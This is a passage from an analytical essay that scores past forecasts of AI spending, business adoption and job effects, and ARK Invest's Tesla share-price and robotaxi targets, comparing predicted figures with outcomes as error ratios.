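Goldman's 2026 report allows a rough comparison. Goldman estimates that AI investment since 2022 will total $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, including about $1 trillion in 2026 itself, which leaves $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. If spending rose each year, at least a third of this, or $267 billion, was spent in 2025. If spending doubled each year, the 2025 figure was $457 billion. Under these assumptions, the 2023 forecast has an error ratio between 0.44 and 0.75. But the 2026 report counts companies' capital spending, whereas Stanford's series measures private investment, so a strict score would require Stanford's own figure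 for 2025.

Goldman was closer on how large the boom might eventually become. In 2023 it estimated that AI investment could peak at 2.5% to 4% of US GDP, and it now expects 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. In 2023 it also expected AI to start affecting investment only in the second half of the decade.

Forecasts by analysts who follow individual companies have also been too low, even over a few months. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in March, in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, that these analysts expected the large cloud companies to spend $667 billion in 2026. This was 62% more than the companies spent in 2025 and 24% more than the same analysts had expected when that earnings season began. Those percentages imply spending of about $412 billion in 2025 and an earlier forecast of about $538 billion for 2026. By August the analysts expected $794 billion.

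If the companies do spend $794 billion, the estimate from the start of the year will have an error ratio of 0.68. The error is larger when measured by the change in spending, because the increase would be $382 billion, about three times the $126 billion that analysts expected.

Gartner raised its forecasts for 2026 over the same months. Its forecast for growth in all information technology (IT) spending rose from 9.8% (Gartner, 2025) to 14.2% by July (Gartner, 2026). Most of the revision between February and April came from data centres.

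| Forecast for 2026 | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud companies' capital spending, analysts' average | $538 billion (start of the year) | $794 billion (August) | 48% |
| AI models, Gartner | $25.8 billion (September 2025) | $32.6 billion (May) | 27% |
| Data centre systems, Gartner | $650 billion (February) | $788 billion (April) | 21% |
| All IT, Gartner | $6.08 trillion (October 2025) | $6.37 trillion (July) | 5% |

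IDC made the most striking mistake. In February 2025, its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025) predicted that spending would pass $200 billion in 2028. I-Connect007's *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025* shows that spending was already running at more than $340 billion a year by the third quarter of 2025. By October, IDC had issued a far higher forecast of $758 billion for 2029, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758 Billion by 2029*.

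### Why these forecasts were too low when value forecasts were too high

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2016: AI spending in 2020 | $47 billion | $50 billion | 0.94 |
| Gartner, 2021: AI software in 2022 | $62.5 billion | $64–124 billion | 0.50–0.98 |
| IDC, 2020: AI spending in 2024 | $110 billion | $228–316 billion | 0.35–0.48 |
| Tractica, 2020: AI software in 2025 | $126 billion | $145–283 billion | 0.45–0.87 |
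| IDC, 2021: AI spending in 2025 | $204 billion | $417 billion | 0.49 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023: AI investment in 2025 | $200 billion | $267–457 billion | 0.44–0.75 |
| Analysts, start of 2026: cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 | $538 billion | $794 billion (expected) | 0.68 |

Every ratio is below 1, whereas the ratios for forecasts of business value and GDP were mostly well above 1. Gartner's forecast of business value for 2022 was probably too high, but its forecast of software revenue for that year was about right or too low.

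The pattern is weaker evidence than seven results in a row would suggest. Research firms tend to widen their definitions over time, which raises the outcome and makes old forecasts look too low. The forecasts also share one large surprise, the boom that followed ChatGPT. The two with target dates before the boom were close to at least one reasonable measure of the outcome, and the five with later dates all missed the boom to some extent. A slump in AI spending could make a whole group of forecasts too high. Still, the capital spending figures come from company accounts, so changing definitions can't explain why analysts were so far off in 2026.

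The contrast with value forecasts comes partly from their different time horizons. Analysts usually forecast spending for the next year or two, for which companies have already ordered much of the equipment, while PwC and McKinsey forecast more than a decade ahead. A short horizon keeps errors small, but it doesn't explain why the errors were all in the same direction.

Some forecasts of AI spending were too low partly because they assumed that growth would soon slow sharply. IDC reported in February 2025 that spending on AI infrastructure was $47.4 billion in the first half of 2024, up 97% from a year earlier. Its forecast of just over $200 billion for 2028 required growth of only about 20% a year from that rate of spending. Goldman's 2023 forecast also assumed growth of about 20% a year. Assuming a slowdown is usually sensible, because very fast growth rarely lasts, but it produces low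 forecasts for as long as a boom continues.

Analysts of individual companies rely heavily on guidance, the companies' own statements about what they plan to spend. The 24% jump in early 2026 came during an earnings season, when companies update their guidance, which suggests analysts were following the companies rather than anticipating them. If managers announce only what they are sure to spend and add more when demand is strong, analysts who follow their guidance will keep underestimating spending.

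Spending also comes before benefits. Goldman's economists wrote in 2023 that companies would probably invest before AI did much for productivity. A cloud company pays for a data centre before anyone uses it, and customers may need years to reorganise their work around what it provides. A few companies can double AI investment on their own, but millions of firms have to change how they work for AI to produce trillions of dollars of value. Gartner (2026) found in May that technology companies were still driving most AI spending, while other organisations mainly used AI for small improvements.

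Forecasters still expect growth in AI spending to slow. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* reports that Gartner now expects spending of $2.67 trillion in 2026, up 49.5% in a year. Its forecast of $5.95 trillion in 2030 implies growth of 22% a year after that. Past forecasts of this kind have been too low, but growth has to slow eventually. If spending kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass $13 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world economic output.

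### Why high spending doesn't show that AI pays

If capital spending doubles as forecast, AI will have to earn more to be worthwhile. Spending can also rise without companies getting more for it, for example if chips become more expensive. Nvidia's shareholders benefit when it sells more chips, but those sales don't show whether the cloud companies buying the chips will earn the money back.

Companies may also invest because they fear falling behind. IDC's Ritu Jyoti said in 2020 that companies would adopt AI "not just because they can, but because they must". A company in that position may spend heavily on AI that only keeps it level with its competitors.

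Few companies have reported how much they gain from AI. Lichtenberg writes that 70% of S&P 500 companies discussed AI on their earnings calls in early 2026, but only 10% gave a number for its effect in a particular use and 1% for its effect on earnings. Those that measured productivity on particular tasks reported a median gain of about 30%, mainly in customer support and software development. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so 30% is probably higher than the typical gain.

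The data centres' profitability depends on future revenue, and forecasts of that revenue may be too low as well. S&P Global (2025) expected generative AI software to bring in $103 billion in 2029 and warned that the industry probably couldn't pay for its planned infrastructure unless revenue grew much faster. Revenue has since grown much faster. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined revenue of about $100 billion a year, at an annualised rate, by July 2026.

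According to a more recent calculation based on Gartner's figures, described on Software Strategies Blog, the owners of AI infrastructure need more than $14 trillion of revenue through 2032 to cover their investment and financing and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects no more than $8 trillion. It also estimates that owners who require that return could have to write down more than $4 trillion of assets.

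The $6 trillion gap would close if Gartner's revenue forecast had an error ratio of 0.57 or lower, and IDC's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were both that far off. But this assumes that Gartner's cost estimate is right, and forecasters have underestimated AI spending too. If the infrastructure costs 50% more than Gartner assumes, its owners will need about $21 trillion.

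## Scoring forecasts of adoption and jobs

Investment in AI data centres can only pay off if enough companies use AI. In 2018 the simulation behind the McKinsey Global Institute's GDP forecast projected that about 70% of companies would be using at least one type of AI by 2030. By the measure in McKinsey's yearly survey, adoption passed 70% in 2024. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and found that nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one business function.

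### How many companies use AI

The 70% and the nine in ten don't measure the same thing. McKinsey's simulation weighted companies by economic activity, so a large bank counts for as much as thousands of small shops. The survey counts each respondent once, with an adjustment for the size of their country's economy. More than a third of respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and people who answer a McKinsey survey about AI are probably keener on it than most.

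McKinsey has also changed what counts as using AI. In 2017 an organisation had to use it in a core part of the business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019 it had to have built at least one AI capability into its processes or products. From 2020 it only had to have adopted AI in one function, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in one function. The share of organisations counted as using AI fell from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, when the definition changed, and it's unlikely that so many gave up AI that year. A test closer to the 2017 one would give a much lower figure today, because only 44% of the organisations that use AI (about 39% of all respondents) say they are at least scaling it across the enterprise. The other AI users are still experimenting or running pilots.

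Official surveys also give lower figures. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes was 25.0% in the survey period ending 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied). *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts the share among firms with at least 250 employees at about 41% in early October. In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu.

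The Census Bureau has changed its question as well. Until November 2025 it asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the share saying yes rose to about 18%. In October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but this made little difference to the answers.

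*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In a survey of senior executives, firms that use AI employed 78% of the labour force. Allen thinks the figures probably differ mainly because the surveys count different things. Large firms use AI most and employ most people, but the Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one business each.

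*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the share only from 18% to 32%. The other 46 points of the gap between 18% and 78% must have another cause. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to say they use AI. Executives may also count very light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms in four countries use AI, but that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

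More than half of businesses paid for AI by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). This is another fairly easy standard to meet, since a single subscription would presumably be enough.

If the Census share keeps rising by about 8 percentage points a year, it will be close to 60% at the end of 2030, and higher if weighted by firm size. McKinsey's projection therefore looks about right for the United States even on the strictest of these measures, and on the loosest measure it came true years early. Scoring the projection for the whole world would require comparable surveys from many more countries.

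Companies have had mixed success in forecasting their own use of AI. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* compares what businesses expected with what they reported six months later. On average, expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use, though an error of that size would be large for 2023, when fewer than 5% of businesses used AI. In the third quarter of that year, businesses expected the share to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Adoption then exceeded expectations for a while, and recently the two have been close.

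### High adoption, little profit

Companies were using AI more deeply than a year earlier, but the share of McKinsey's respondents who attribute any operating profit to it stayed about the same, at 37%. The share who attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and call its effect significant was also unchanged, at only about 6%. Among AI users, the share who were at least scaling it rose from 38% to 44%. Among large organisations, the share scaling AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with several steps, rose from 27% to 40%.

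Individual workers are more positive, and 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity. Many also report savings in particular departments. In supply chain management, about four in ten of those using AI say it has reduced costs, mostly by 10% or less. Savings of this size can easily go unnoticed in a company's accounts. If a department accounts for 5% of a company's costs and AI makes it 8% cheaper to run, total costs fall by 0.4%, which is less than the effect of an ordinary change in fuel prices or wages.

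Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. They take this as a sign that redesign produces the profit. Redesign may do so, but the successful group had only 92 respondents, and companies that already earn well from AI have more money and more reason to reorganise around it.

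Many forecasts of business value multiply the number of adopters by the gain for each one. For the Internet of Things, McKinsey blamed most of its error on slow adoption. AI adoption has been as fast as McKinsey projected or faster, so the shortfall is in the gain per adopter. High adoption therefore doesn't show that a trillion-dollar estimate is coming true, even if a vendor cites it as evidence.

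### Jobs lost and jobs created

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs are hard to check. Governments count total jobs every month, but few record why a job appeared or disappeared. Total employment figures can therefore show that a forecast was wrong only if it predicted a very large effect.

In 2016 Forrester expected AI and related technology to eliminate 11% of US jobs by 2021 and create 5%, a net loss of 6%, according to CIO Dive. Forrester's *Robots, AI Will Replace 7% Of US Jobs By 2025* forecast that 16% of jobs would disappear and 9% would be created, a net loss of 7%.

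By 2025 American employers had nearly 160 million people on their payrolls, about 15 million more than in 2016. This alone doesn't refute Forrester, since there could have been even more jobs without AI. But if AI had caused a net loss of 7%, there would have been about 12 million more jobs without it. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026, or roughly 7 million people. Even if AI had put all of them out of work, another 5 million people would have had to stop looking for a job to make up the 12 million. Some people do give up looking, and hiring had stalled by late 2026, but a loss that large is very hard to believe.

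According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 0.1% of US jobs, whereas Forrester's 16% would be about 25 million jobs. The count misses jobs that companies left unfilled, and some managers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, but neither is likely to account for a more than hundredfold difference.

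Forrester's 2021 forecast can be read more charitably, as saying that the losses would only start that year. The Next Web's *Robots will ‘steal’ six percent of US jobs by 2021, report suggests* (2016) quotes Forrester's Brian Hopkins as writing that "a disruptive tidal wave will begin" by 2021. But the headline put the whole 6% loss by 2021, and Forrester forecast a loss of only 7% by 2025, so it seems to have expected most of the losses to come early. One other Forrester forecast has not yet come due. In *These Automation Technologies Are Reshaping The Workforce*, Forrester says automation will displace 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and create 14.9 million, a net loss of nearly 10 million.

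The effects on jobs that Gartner forecast are too small to check. In *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), Gartner forecast that AI would create 768,000 jobs and eliminate 943,000 in 2018, then create 2.3 million and eliminate 1.8 million in 2020. It expected the net gain to reach 2 million in 2025. US employers alone cut about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020 because of the pandemic, so a net gain of 500,000 from AI would be undetectable in that year's figures.

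(The 2017 press release also settles a question about Gartner's business value forecasts. It contains the $2.9 trillion estimate for AI augmentation in 2021 that Gartner published again in August 2019. Gartner therefore didn't raise its estimate after the April 2018 forecast, which implied about half as much. It had the higher number first and was still using it 16 months after publishing the lower one.)

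The World Economic Forum asks large employers what they expect. Its *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018) announced that machines and algorithms could displace 75 million jobs by 2022 and create 133 million, a net gain of 58 million, although the headline used "will" rather than "could".

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs 2018* (2018) extrapolated these totals to large firms around the world from a survey of companies with about 15 million workers. Those companies expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million, so each expected job loss in the survey stands for about 76 of the 75 million in the headline forecast. If the surveyed firms planned to grow faster than other firms, the extrapolation scaled up their optimism too. Nobody has counted how many jobs machines displaced by 2022, so the forecast can't be scored. By 2023, employers expected a net loss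 of 14 million jobs over five years, in a dataset covering 673 million.

The Forum's forecasts of how much work machines would do are easier to judge because it asked a similar question later. The 2018 figures come from WRAL TechWire, and the later ones from eTrade for all's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023).

| Year of survey | Share of work done by machines at the time | Share employers expected |
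|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 52% by 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

In 2020 employers expected the share of work done by machines to rise 14 points in five years. At a steady pace it would have risen 8 points by 2023, but it had risen only one, an error ratio of about 8. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) acknowledges that automation had been slower than employers expected. These figures are employers' guesses about their own companies, and it isn't obvious how to count the share of a nurse's or a manager's work that machines do. But the same kind of people supplied both the forecast and the outcome, so it's hard to blame the miss on how the share was measured.

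### Why 300 million exposed jobs isn't 300 million losses

Goldman Sachs' March 2023 report is best known for its estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or assist with. Goldman's economists added up these shares across many workers, so the 300 million figure is an amount of work expressed in full-time jobs.

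Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers and AI could do 30% of each one's work, the equivalent of three exposed jobs. The insurer might dismiss three people, keep all ten and handle more claims, or reject the software because it costs too much or makes too many mistakes. The exposure is three jobs in every case, whether three people lose their jobs or none do.

The 300 million figure also has no date and leaves out any new jobs that AI might create, so it would be a mistake to score it as a forecast of layoffs. Testing it as an estimate of potential would mean checking whether AI can do the tasks Goldman listed. In late 2026 AI can do much that Goldman assumed it couldn't, so the figure may now be too low as a measure of what AI could technically take over.

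### What employers expected and what they did

Employers' plans for their own companies have been poor forecasts even a year ahead. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change in who responded doesn't explain the gap.

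Respondents also overestimated how often AI would increase their workforce. In 2025, 13% expected an increase, and 8% later reported one. Two thirds reported little or no effect.

For the coming year, 39% expect AI to reduce their workforce. If they are wrong by the same proportion as last time, about 17% will report cuts in 2027, which is still more than in 2026.

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. If the 2.0% is a share of all businesses, it equals about 11% of those using AI, close to McKinsey's 14%. However, two years earlier 5.4% reported an effect when only about 5% of firms used AI, so the Bureau may have put the question only to AI users. In that case, only 2.0%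 of AI users reported a decrease, far below McKinsey's 14%.

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Gizmodo reported this share as about 80%; the higher figure makes AI's likely effect on national productivity so far even smaller. The executives expect AI to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%.

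Some evidence suggests that staff cuts will become more common as companies use AI more heavily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI in more business functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to have reduced staff. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no clear link to staff cuts once the study accounted for the company's wider use. The many firms whose employees use a chatbot occasionally may therefore be a poor guide to how staffing will change once companies build AI into their operations.

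### Gartner's short predictions

Gartner also publishes one-sentence predictions, each with a date attached. They are easy to quote but usually leave out the definitions needed to score them.

| Prediction | Due | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| One in five workers with mostly nonroutine tasks will rely on AI | 2022 | Only after deciding what "rely" means |
| 72% of customer interactions will involve emerging technologies | 2022 | No |
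| Retailers' efforts to replace sales staff with AI will fail | 2022 | Only loosely |
| Half of organisations will reach the "stabilization stage" of using AI | 2025 | Roughly: somewhat too high |
| Companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial | End of 2025 | Yes, with a suitable survey |
| Use of traditional search engines will fall 25% | 2026 | Yes, with the search companies' data |

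Whether the first prediction came true depends on what "relying" on AI means. According to Allen, only 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, so if relying on AI means daily use, Gartner was probably a few years early. But one of Gartner's examples was software that picks the top five emails in an inbox, and if that counts, the prediction may have come true well before 2022.

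Gartner's 72% figure can't be checked because nobody counts all the world's customer interactions. It would also include customers texting human employees, since Gartner classed mobile messaging as an emerging technology.

Gartner's "stabilization stage" prediction can be compared with McKinsey's survey if reaching that stage means about the same as scaling AI across the enterprise, which it may not. Gartner predicted 50%, and McKinsey found that 38% of organisations using AI had scaled it across the enterprise in 2025, an error ratio of about 1.3. Including organisations that don't use AI raises the ratio to 1.5. This is one of the better results among the forecasts of adoption.

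Anyone scoring Gartner's prediction about abandoned projects would have to define a project and decide when it counts as abandoned. A company that tries ten chatbots in a month and keeps the best one has abandoned nine, but this may be a sensible way to choose software. A third of organisations using AI were still at the pilot stage in mid-2026, and many of those pilots could continue for years without anybody cancelling them. Gartner also predicted "at least" 30%, so the prediction comes true whether companies abandon 30% of their projects or 95%.

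Gartner's search prediction has the clearest measure, the number of searches, but only the search companies have complete counts, and they rarely publish them. Advertising revenue is a poor substitute, since Google can earn more while people search less. The result also depends on whether "traditional search" includes a Google search that returns an AI-written answer above the links, which combines a search engine with a chatbot. If it does, the prediction can come true only if people search Google less, but if it doesn't, Google could make the prediction come true by showing AI answers on more results pages.

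## Scoring ARK Invest's forecasts

ARK Invest's forecasts for Tesla are much easier to score than Gartner's predictions, because each gives a share price and a year. Tesla sells electric cars, but ARK values it mainly as an AI company. In ARK's latest model, from October 2026, 80% of Tesla's value in 2031 comes from robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver.

ARK estimates the size of markets in its yearly *Big Ideas* report. It also values individual companies and publishes the models online, so anyone can change an assumption and rerun them.

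### How ARK gets a price for Tesla

ARK uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. *ARK's Expected Value For Tesla In 2026* (Keeney, 2022) describes a version with 38 inputs.

1. ARK chooses a range for each input and decides how likely the values in it are.
2. A computer picks one value at random for each input and works out Tesla's sales, profits and share price in 2026.
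3. It repeats this a million times.
4. ARK averages the million share prices to get the expected value, $4,600. A quarter of the results are at or below the bear case, $2,900, and a quarter are at or above the bull case, $5,800.

These are the ranges for four of the inputs. "Downside" and "upside" are one standard deviation from the middle, so in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of the draws would fall between them.

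| Input | Worst case | Downside | Upside | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year Tesla launches robotaxis | 2030 | 2026 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Fastest yearly growth in car production | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
| Highest gross margin on cars | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Investment per car of new capacity | $14,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

Running the model a million times adds no information about Tesla. Suppose an analyst believes that a carmaker will sell between 5 million and 10 million cars a year, with every number equally likely, and that the company will be worth $100,000 for each car it sells. A million draws give an average value of $750 billion, a bear case of $625 billion and a bull case of $875 billion. If the company sells 2 million cars, it is worth $200 billion, a value that none of the draws produced. The spread of results reflects only the analyst's uncertainty about car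 sales, so it can't show whether the analyst's range was wrong.

ARK also describes its inputs as independent. If the computer draws each one separately, high and low draws partly cancel out, which narrows the range of results. For example, if four businesses are each expected to earn $100 billion, give or take $20 billion, and their earnings are unrelated, the total is $400 billion, give or take $40 billion (20 × √4). If their earnings rise and fall together, such as when the same recession hits all four, the margin is $80 billion.

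### The targets for 2025 and 2026

Tesla split its shares three for one in August 2022, so each share was then worth a third as much. ARK set its 2021 and 2022 targets before the split, so anyone comparing them with today's price has to divide them by three.

| Published | Target year | Bear | Expected | Bull | Actual price | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 2025 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,333 | $450 | 2.2 |
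| April 2022 | 2026 | $967 | $1,533 | $1,933 | $358 (6 November) | 4.3 |

The $450 price at the end of 2025 is calculated from two figures in an article. *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a price of $368.06 in October 2026, down 18.16% since the start of the year. The November price comes from *Tesla Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

The 2021 forecast was too high by a factor of 2.2, and Tesla ended 2025 below the bear case. ARK had given a one in four chance of a price at or below the bear case, so that result alone doesn't discredit the model. The error is larger when measured by the change in price. Fortune (2021) reported that Tesla's shares rose 6.2% to $698 after ARK published the forecast, so they had been at about $657, or $219 adjusted for the later split. ARK expected them to rise by $781 from that price, 3.4 times the actual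 rise of $231. Investors who bought at that price still doubled their money, while the S&P 500 rose by about 75%.

The 2022 forecast has a few weeks left, but Tesla's price would have to rise to 2.7 times its current level to reach the bear case. ARK expected each share to gain $1,200 from its starting price of $333, and by early November it had gained about $26. If the logarithms of ARK's million simulated prices followed a bell curve with the published bear and bull cases as its quartiles, only about 1 in 200 would be as low as the early November price of $358. The true proportion may be higher, because Tesla never launched robotaxis within the forecast period in 9% of the simulations.

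The exact ratio depends on which day's Tesla share price is used. EconoTimes' *Tesla Closes at $343.69 After Losing $41.50 on Thursday* (2026) describes a fall of almost 11% on 5 November, which raised the 2022 forecast's error ratio from 4.0 to 4.5.

Ignoring the split makes the misses look three times as large. The error ratio becomes 6.7 for the 2021 forecast ($3,000 against $450) and 12.8 for the 2022 forecast ($4,600 against $358). Ignoring the split also hides that ARK kept raising its targets. The published target fell from $4,600 in 2022 to $2,000 in 2023, but adjusted for the split it rose from $1,533 to $2,000.

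Critics make other mistakes too. In early 2026, Transparency Lab's *the $2,617 question* (2026) listed two earlier ARK targets for Tesla as missed, "$4,000 by 2024" and "$2,000 by 2027", although the second still had almost two years left. The first may be a garbled version of a well-known ARK target from 2018, which Tesla reached in 2021.

### Higher targets, narrower ranges

ARK has since published three more models. The targets for 2027 and 2029 come from *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2027* (ARK Invest, 2023) and *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024). The bear and bull cases for 2031 come from a Chinese news report, *方舟预测特斯拉(TSLA.US) 2031 年涨 1100%，五年内或合并 SpaceX(SPCX.US)* (金融界, 2026). All prices are adjusted for stock splits.

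| Target year | Bear | Expected | Bull | Bull ÷ bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,333 | 2.7 |
| 2026 | $967 | $1,533 | $1,933 | 2.0 |
| 2027 | $1,400 | $2,000 | $2,500 | 1.8 |
| 2029 | $2,000 | $2,600 | $3,100 | 1.6 |
| 2031 | $3,300 | $4,400 | $5,000 | 1.5 |

The ranges have become steadily narrower, although every model looks about five years ahead and the first two forecasts missed. They are also very narrow for a share like Tesla's. If a share price moves at random with yearly volatility σ, the ratio between its upper and lower quartiles after T years is

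e^(2 × 0.674 × σ × √T)

With volatility of 50%, which is low for Tesla, the ratio after five years is 4.5. ARK could reply that over five years prices move towards what a company is worth rather than at random, and that its research can estimate that worth. The results for 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that it can do so within a factor of 1.5.

### Cars, profits and the share price

Tesla's car sales fell much further short of ARK's forecasts than its share price did. CleanTechnica's *Diving Into Ark Invest’s Tesla 2025 Analysis* (2021) reproduces ARK's examples of what the bear and bull cases could look like, in which Tesla sells 5 million and 10 million cars in 2025. Tesla sold about 1.6 million. The bear example was about three times actual sales, while the bear case's share price was only 11% too high.

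The difference comes from what investors will pay for Tesla's earnings. In the bear and bull examples of its 2022 model, ARK valued Tesla at 14.5 and 17 times its yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). Tesla's EBITDA was $15 billion in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026). At $358 a share, investors are paying roughly 80 times that amount. At either of ARK's multiples, a share would cost less than $100.

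Keeney called the low multiple a conservative choice, and it was. But it means the share price held up for a reason that wasn't in the model. Investors now pay a high price for the profits they expect Tesla to make from robotaxis and robots, the same profits ARK is forecasting. A high share price is therefore partly a measure of how many investors share ARK's hopes, and it can reach ARK's target before Tesla has earned any of those profits.

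### When Tesla would launch robotaxis

In 2021 ARK gave Tesla a 50% chance of achieving fully autonomous driving by 2025. In later models, ARK forecast a launch date for robotaxis and attributed most of Tesla's value to them.

| Model | Expected launch | Robotaxis' share of Tesla's value |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 2024 | 60% |
| April 2023 | Late 2024 | 67% |
| June 2024 | Late 2025 | Nearly 90% |
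| October 2026 | Already running | 80% |

In each of the first three models, the launch was about a year and a half to two years away. ARK became more confident of a launch as the date slipped. In 2022, 9% of its cases had no launch in the forecast period, but by 2024 Keeney and colleagues called the chance of no launch in that period "de minimis".

That choice had a large effect on the bear case. Keeney and colleagues calculated that without robotaxis their 2029 target would be about $350 instead of $2,600. Fortune (2024) pointed out that ARK left this possibility out of its bear case, which was still $2,000. If ARK had given that outcome a 30% chance, the expected value would have been about $1,925 (0.7 × $2,600 + 0.3 × $350), still eleven times the share price at the time. But the bear case, which is the 25th percentile of the results, would have dropped to around $350.

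Tesla's share price in November 2026 was close to that $350, but this doesn't mean investors have given up on robotaxis. In the 2024 model's expected case, Tesla's vehicle production grew by 45% a year after 2024, but Tesla actually sold fewer cars in 2025 than in 2023. Without robotaxis and robots, it would presumably be worth far less than $350 a share today.

ARK's 2024 estimate of the launch date, late 2025, was good. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. ARK says Tesla took about seven months to drive its first million unsupervised miles, and *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced this milestone on 3 September 2026, so some cars started running without an employee around the beginning of that year. The 2024 estimate is within about six months of either date, while the 2023 estimate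 was roughly six months to a year too early. The change in Austin was gradual, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) said full autonomy there seemed to have arrived only in August.

ARK was much further off on the size of the service. Its bear example from 2022 had Tesla earning $51 billion from robotaxis in 2026, and its bull example $486 billion. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles in total by 2 December 2026, but notes that the figure may include supervised driving and tests. Even if passengers had paid $2 for each of those miles, Tesla would have taken in $20 million, less than a two-thousandth of the amount in the bear example.

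Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles. Lambert (2026) found in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but that Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had just 34 cars in Houston.

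But the service is growing quickly. Tesla had reported only 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, counted 285 registrations of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel, on one day in November. Riders had seen fewer than half of the 1,107 registered cars on the road.

ARK's 2031 target assumes that Tesla will have deployed about 8.1 million robotaxis by then. To get there from the number of registered Cybercabs, the total would have to grow almost sixfold every year for five years. ARK expects the robotaxis to bring Tesla $753 billion of net revenue a year, or $93,000 per car. If Tesla kept $1 for every mile with a passenger, each car would have to carry passengers 255 miles every day of the year. If some had worn out by 2031, the rest would have to carry passengers even farther.

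### What ARK got right

ARK became famous for a forecast that sounded just as unlikely. In 2018 its founder, Cathie Wood, said Tesla would reach $4,000 a share within five years. Benzinga notes that it did, after adjusting for splits. Tesla also split its shares five for one in 2020, so $4,000 in 2018 equals about $267 today, and the price first passed that level in January 2021, two years early. By April 2023, about five years after the forecast, the price had fallen back to $184, according to ARK's own report.

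The January 2020 forecast is more impressive because it was close at the target date. ARK expected Tesla to trade at $7,000 a share in 2024, or $467 after adjusting for later stock splits, and the shares ended that year at about $404, an error ratio of 1.2. ARK had predicted an almost elevenfold rise in five years, and the shares rose more than ninefold.

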